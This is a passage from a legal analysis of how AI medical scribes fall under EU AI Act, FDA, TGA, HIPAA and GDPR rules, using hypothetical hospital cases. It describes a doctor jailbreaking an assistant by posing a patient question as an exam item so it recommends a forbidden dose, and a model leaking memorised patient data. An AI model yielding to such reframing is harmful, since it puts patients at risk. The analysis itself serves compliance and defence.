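The EU's AI Act deals with attacks more explicitly. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must cover poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection and training-data extraction fit this list fairly well. A jailbreak by Dr Lind fits less well because she is an authorised user. Corvane could argue that the wording on third parties doesn't cover her jailbreak, though a regulator could reply that the general duty of robustness does.

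Corvane has this duty as the system's provider. Hospitals that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, arrange human oversight, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

Many AI scribes may not be high-risk. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is normally high-risk only if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. Some lawyers and companies have treated a scribe that only drafts notes for a doctor to review as not being a medical device. According to Legal 500, opinion is moving towards treating scribes as devices, and even as devices that need independent assessment, but the debate continues. Software for emergency patient triage is on a separate high-risk list.

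The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the separate list, which includes emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR's security duty was not delayed, so a European hospital can already rely on it.

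### Stated use and medical-device rules

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals, provided that it works with medical information, does not analyse medical images or signals, supports the professional's decision, and lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse ECG waveforms and its rule against relying mainly on the output closely match these conditions. Such clauses may be meant to keep a product outside device law as well as to protect patients.

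None of the four conditions concerns hostile inputs, so a vendor can meet them without showing the FDA how its assistant responds to a jailbreak or a forged letter. Patient-facing software can't use this exemption, because no professional reviews the advice.

The FDA asks for much more when a product is a medical device. Makers of connected devices need a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of each device's software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also calls for a threat model, penetration tests, and an account of how one attack could harm many patients, which is relevant to a service shared by several hospitals. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists poisoned data, inputs that make a model misclassify, and leaks of training data among the threats to consider. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it can expect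 questions when it applies for approval.

A jailbreak exposes a weakness in rules based on stated use. If Dr Lind gets a note-taking product to diagnose Mr Hale, she changes what it does, but Corvane still sells it for taking notes. One jailbreak would probably not make the product a medical device. That could change if there were evidence that Corvane knew doctors routinely used it for diagnosis and promoted it for that purpose.

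Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has written more specific guidance for scribes. A scribe that only records, transcribes and summarises what the clinician and patient said is not a medical device, but it probably becomes one if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment the clinician hasn't mentioned. The TGA considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design and marketing, so a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't by itself exempt a product with diagnostic features. Developers should reduce the risk of reasonably foreseeable misuse through design or other protections before relying on warnings.

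After the published tests on Heidi, a scribe company would struggle to argue that jailbreaking is unforeseeable. What counts as protection by design is less clear. An instruction in the system prompt is part of the product, but Heidi's instruction failed against typed messages. An output check that blocks diagnoses the doctor never mentioned would be stronger evidence of effort, though it can also make mistakes.

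### The Australian review and Heidi

The TGA identified about 100 AI scribe suppliers in Australia and received 40 replies to a voluntary survey. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle*, it then examined the 12 most widely used products, including Heidi. Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two.

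The reported results don't show which group Heidi is in. A health department spokesperson quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* said the TGA does not comment on reviews of individual products. The review covered the most popular scribes and arose from concern about their growing features, so Heidi's inclusion doesn't show that the jailbreak prompted it.

Heidi's chief executive, Thomas Kelly, said before the review ended that the company's product had no features that would make it a medical device, according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*. Heidi has since raised US$340 million, and Kelly now describes a move "from documenting care to helping clinicians act on it". That move could bring Heidi under medical device rules, regardless of the jailbreak.

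In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, announced a move from education to compliance action. She said some suppliers lacked controls for monitoring and reducing foreseeable risks, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). Harradine's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026) lists the TGA's options, which range from warning letters to removal from the device register, civil penalties and prosecution. It also describes a separate review of health chatbots, which was still being planned in July. Suppliers whose chatbots act as medical devices would have to disable the relevant functions or register the product before continuing to supply it.

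Disabling a function is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. A programmer can delete the code behind an "insights" button, but the model's ability to suggest a diagnosis stays in its weights. The TGA may eventually have to decide how reliably vendors must suppress an ability they can't remove.

### Who has to notify whom

The following deadlines apply once an organisation has established that it must report a breach.

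| Law | Who notifies | Whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Vendor | Hospital | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
| HIPAA | Hospital | Patients | The same |
| HIPAA | Hospital | HHS | With the patients if 500 or more are affected, otherwise within 60 days after the end of the year |
| FTC rule | Company outside HIPAA | Users and the FTC | At most 60 days, with a yearly report to the FTC for breaches affecting fewer than 500 |
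| GDPR | Processor | Controller | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | Controller | Privacy authority | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR | Controller | Patients | Without undue delay if the risk is high |

A BAA can shorten the vendor's 60-day deadline for reporting a breach but can't extend it. US state laws may set shorter deadlines. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so European hospitals should check the current text.

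### Dr Lind jailbreaks her own session

Suppose Dr Lind presents a question about Mr Hale as an exam item and gets the assistant to recommend a dose that Corvane's rules forbid. She was entitled to open his chart and nobody else saw it, so there is no presumed breach under HIPAA and nobody has to be notified.

Eastgate should investigate, because Dr Lind is its employee. HIPAA requires Eastgate to have sanctions for staff who break its security policies, and Eastgate needs to check which charts the assistant opened. If the jailbreak also produced Ms Bell's record, which Dr Lind isn't allowed to see, the exception for honest mistakes wouldn't cover a deliberate attempt. Eastgate would then have to notify Ms Bell unless it could show a low probability that her information was compromised.

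Corvane has to repair the guardrail because Eastgate can't change it. Corvane may also have to report the event. HIPAA requires vendors to report security incidents to the hospital, and the definition includes interference with the operation of an information system. It is unsettled whether a jailbreak that exposes no data counts as interference, so the BAA should cover such jailbreaks expressly.

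The product's legal status matters if Mr Hale takes the dose and suffers serious harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers have their own reporting duties. If the assistant is exempt from device law, the FDA may never hear about the case. Dr Lind is accountable for how she treats Mr Hale either way.

### Eastgate sees Fenwick's record

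In the second case, a missing search filter puts Ms Ortiz's note on Dr Lind's screen. Ms Ortiz is Fenwick's patient, and Corvane disclosed her data while working for Fenwick, so Fenwick has to assess the breach and notify her. Eastgate should report what happened, preserve the evidence, and make sure no part of her note has entered Mr Hale's chart.

Fenwick can point out that the recipient, Dr Lind, was a doctor with her own duty of confidentiality, and it can ask for written confirmation that she kept no copy. But she did read the note. HIPAA's exception for accidental disclosures between authorised staff applies only within one organisation or a formal joint care arrangement, and the two hospitals are separate organisations with no such arrangement. Corvane must also find out whether the same fault exposed other patients, because neither hospital can see all the searches.

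Suppose Corvane discovers the fault on 1 March and tells Fenwick on 30 April, the last permitted day. Fenwick would normally have until 29 June to notify Ms Ortiz. But if Corvane counts as Fenwick's agent, which depends largely on how much control Fenwick has over Corvane's work, Corvane's discovery counts as Fenwick's, and Fenwick's deadline would also be 30 April. A hospital should therefore insist on notice within days. In Europe, under the Board's guidance, a controller is considered aware of the breach once its processor has told it, and the 72 hours start then.

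The law is less clear if a Fenwick employee works out an Eastgate patient's diagnosis from the speed of Corvane's answers. The employee has learned health information without receiving any of the record. HIPAA's definitions were not written for shared caches, but a regulator could well call this an impermissible disclosure.

### The model reproduces Mr Hale's details

In the third case, Corvane has trained its model on Eastgate's notes, and an answer to a Fenwick doctor includes Mr Hale's name and a rare diagnosis. Only Corvane can search the training data and the retrieval logs, so it has to establish whether the model memorised the details, fetched them or made them up. If they are real and came from Eastgate's notes, Eastgate has to assess the breach and notify Mr Hale, even though the doctor who saw them was Fenwick's.

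How many other patients Eastgate must notify depends on what Corvane was allowed to do with their notes. If the BAA forbade training, the training was itself an impermissible use of every note in the training set. The presumption of a breach could then apply to thousands of patients whose details the model has never reproduced. Eastgate might try to rebut that presumption with extraction tests, but no rule specifies how many failed attempts would be enough.

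The BAA may instead have allowed Corvane to de-identify the notes and train on the result. HIPAA doesn't protect properly de-identified data. One accepted method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, so a name left in the notes suggests that Corvane did not complete the removal. The other relies on an expert's finding that the risk of identification is very small, and people might dispute that finding over a single missed name. If Corvane got the notes from a source outside HIPAA, such as a public website, the FTC Act and state laws may apply instead.

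Corvane can add an output filter within hours, but the details would remain in the model's weights. A lasting repair would probably require withdrawing the model and training another without the notes. The FTC has required companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data, beginning with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. According to Opinion 28/2024, European authorities can also order a developer to erase a data set or, in some cases, the model itself. Under the opinion, an organisation that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. If Fenwick were in Europe, it could therefore face questions about a model it did not help train, and it would need Corvane's list of data sources to answer them.
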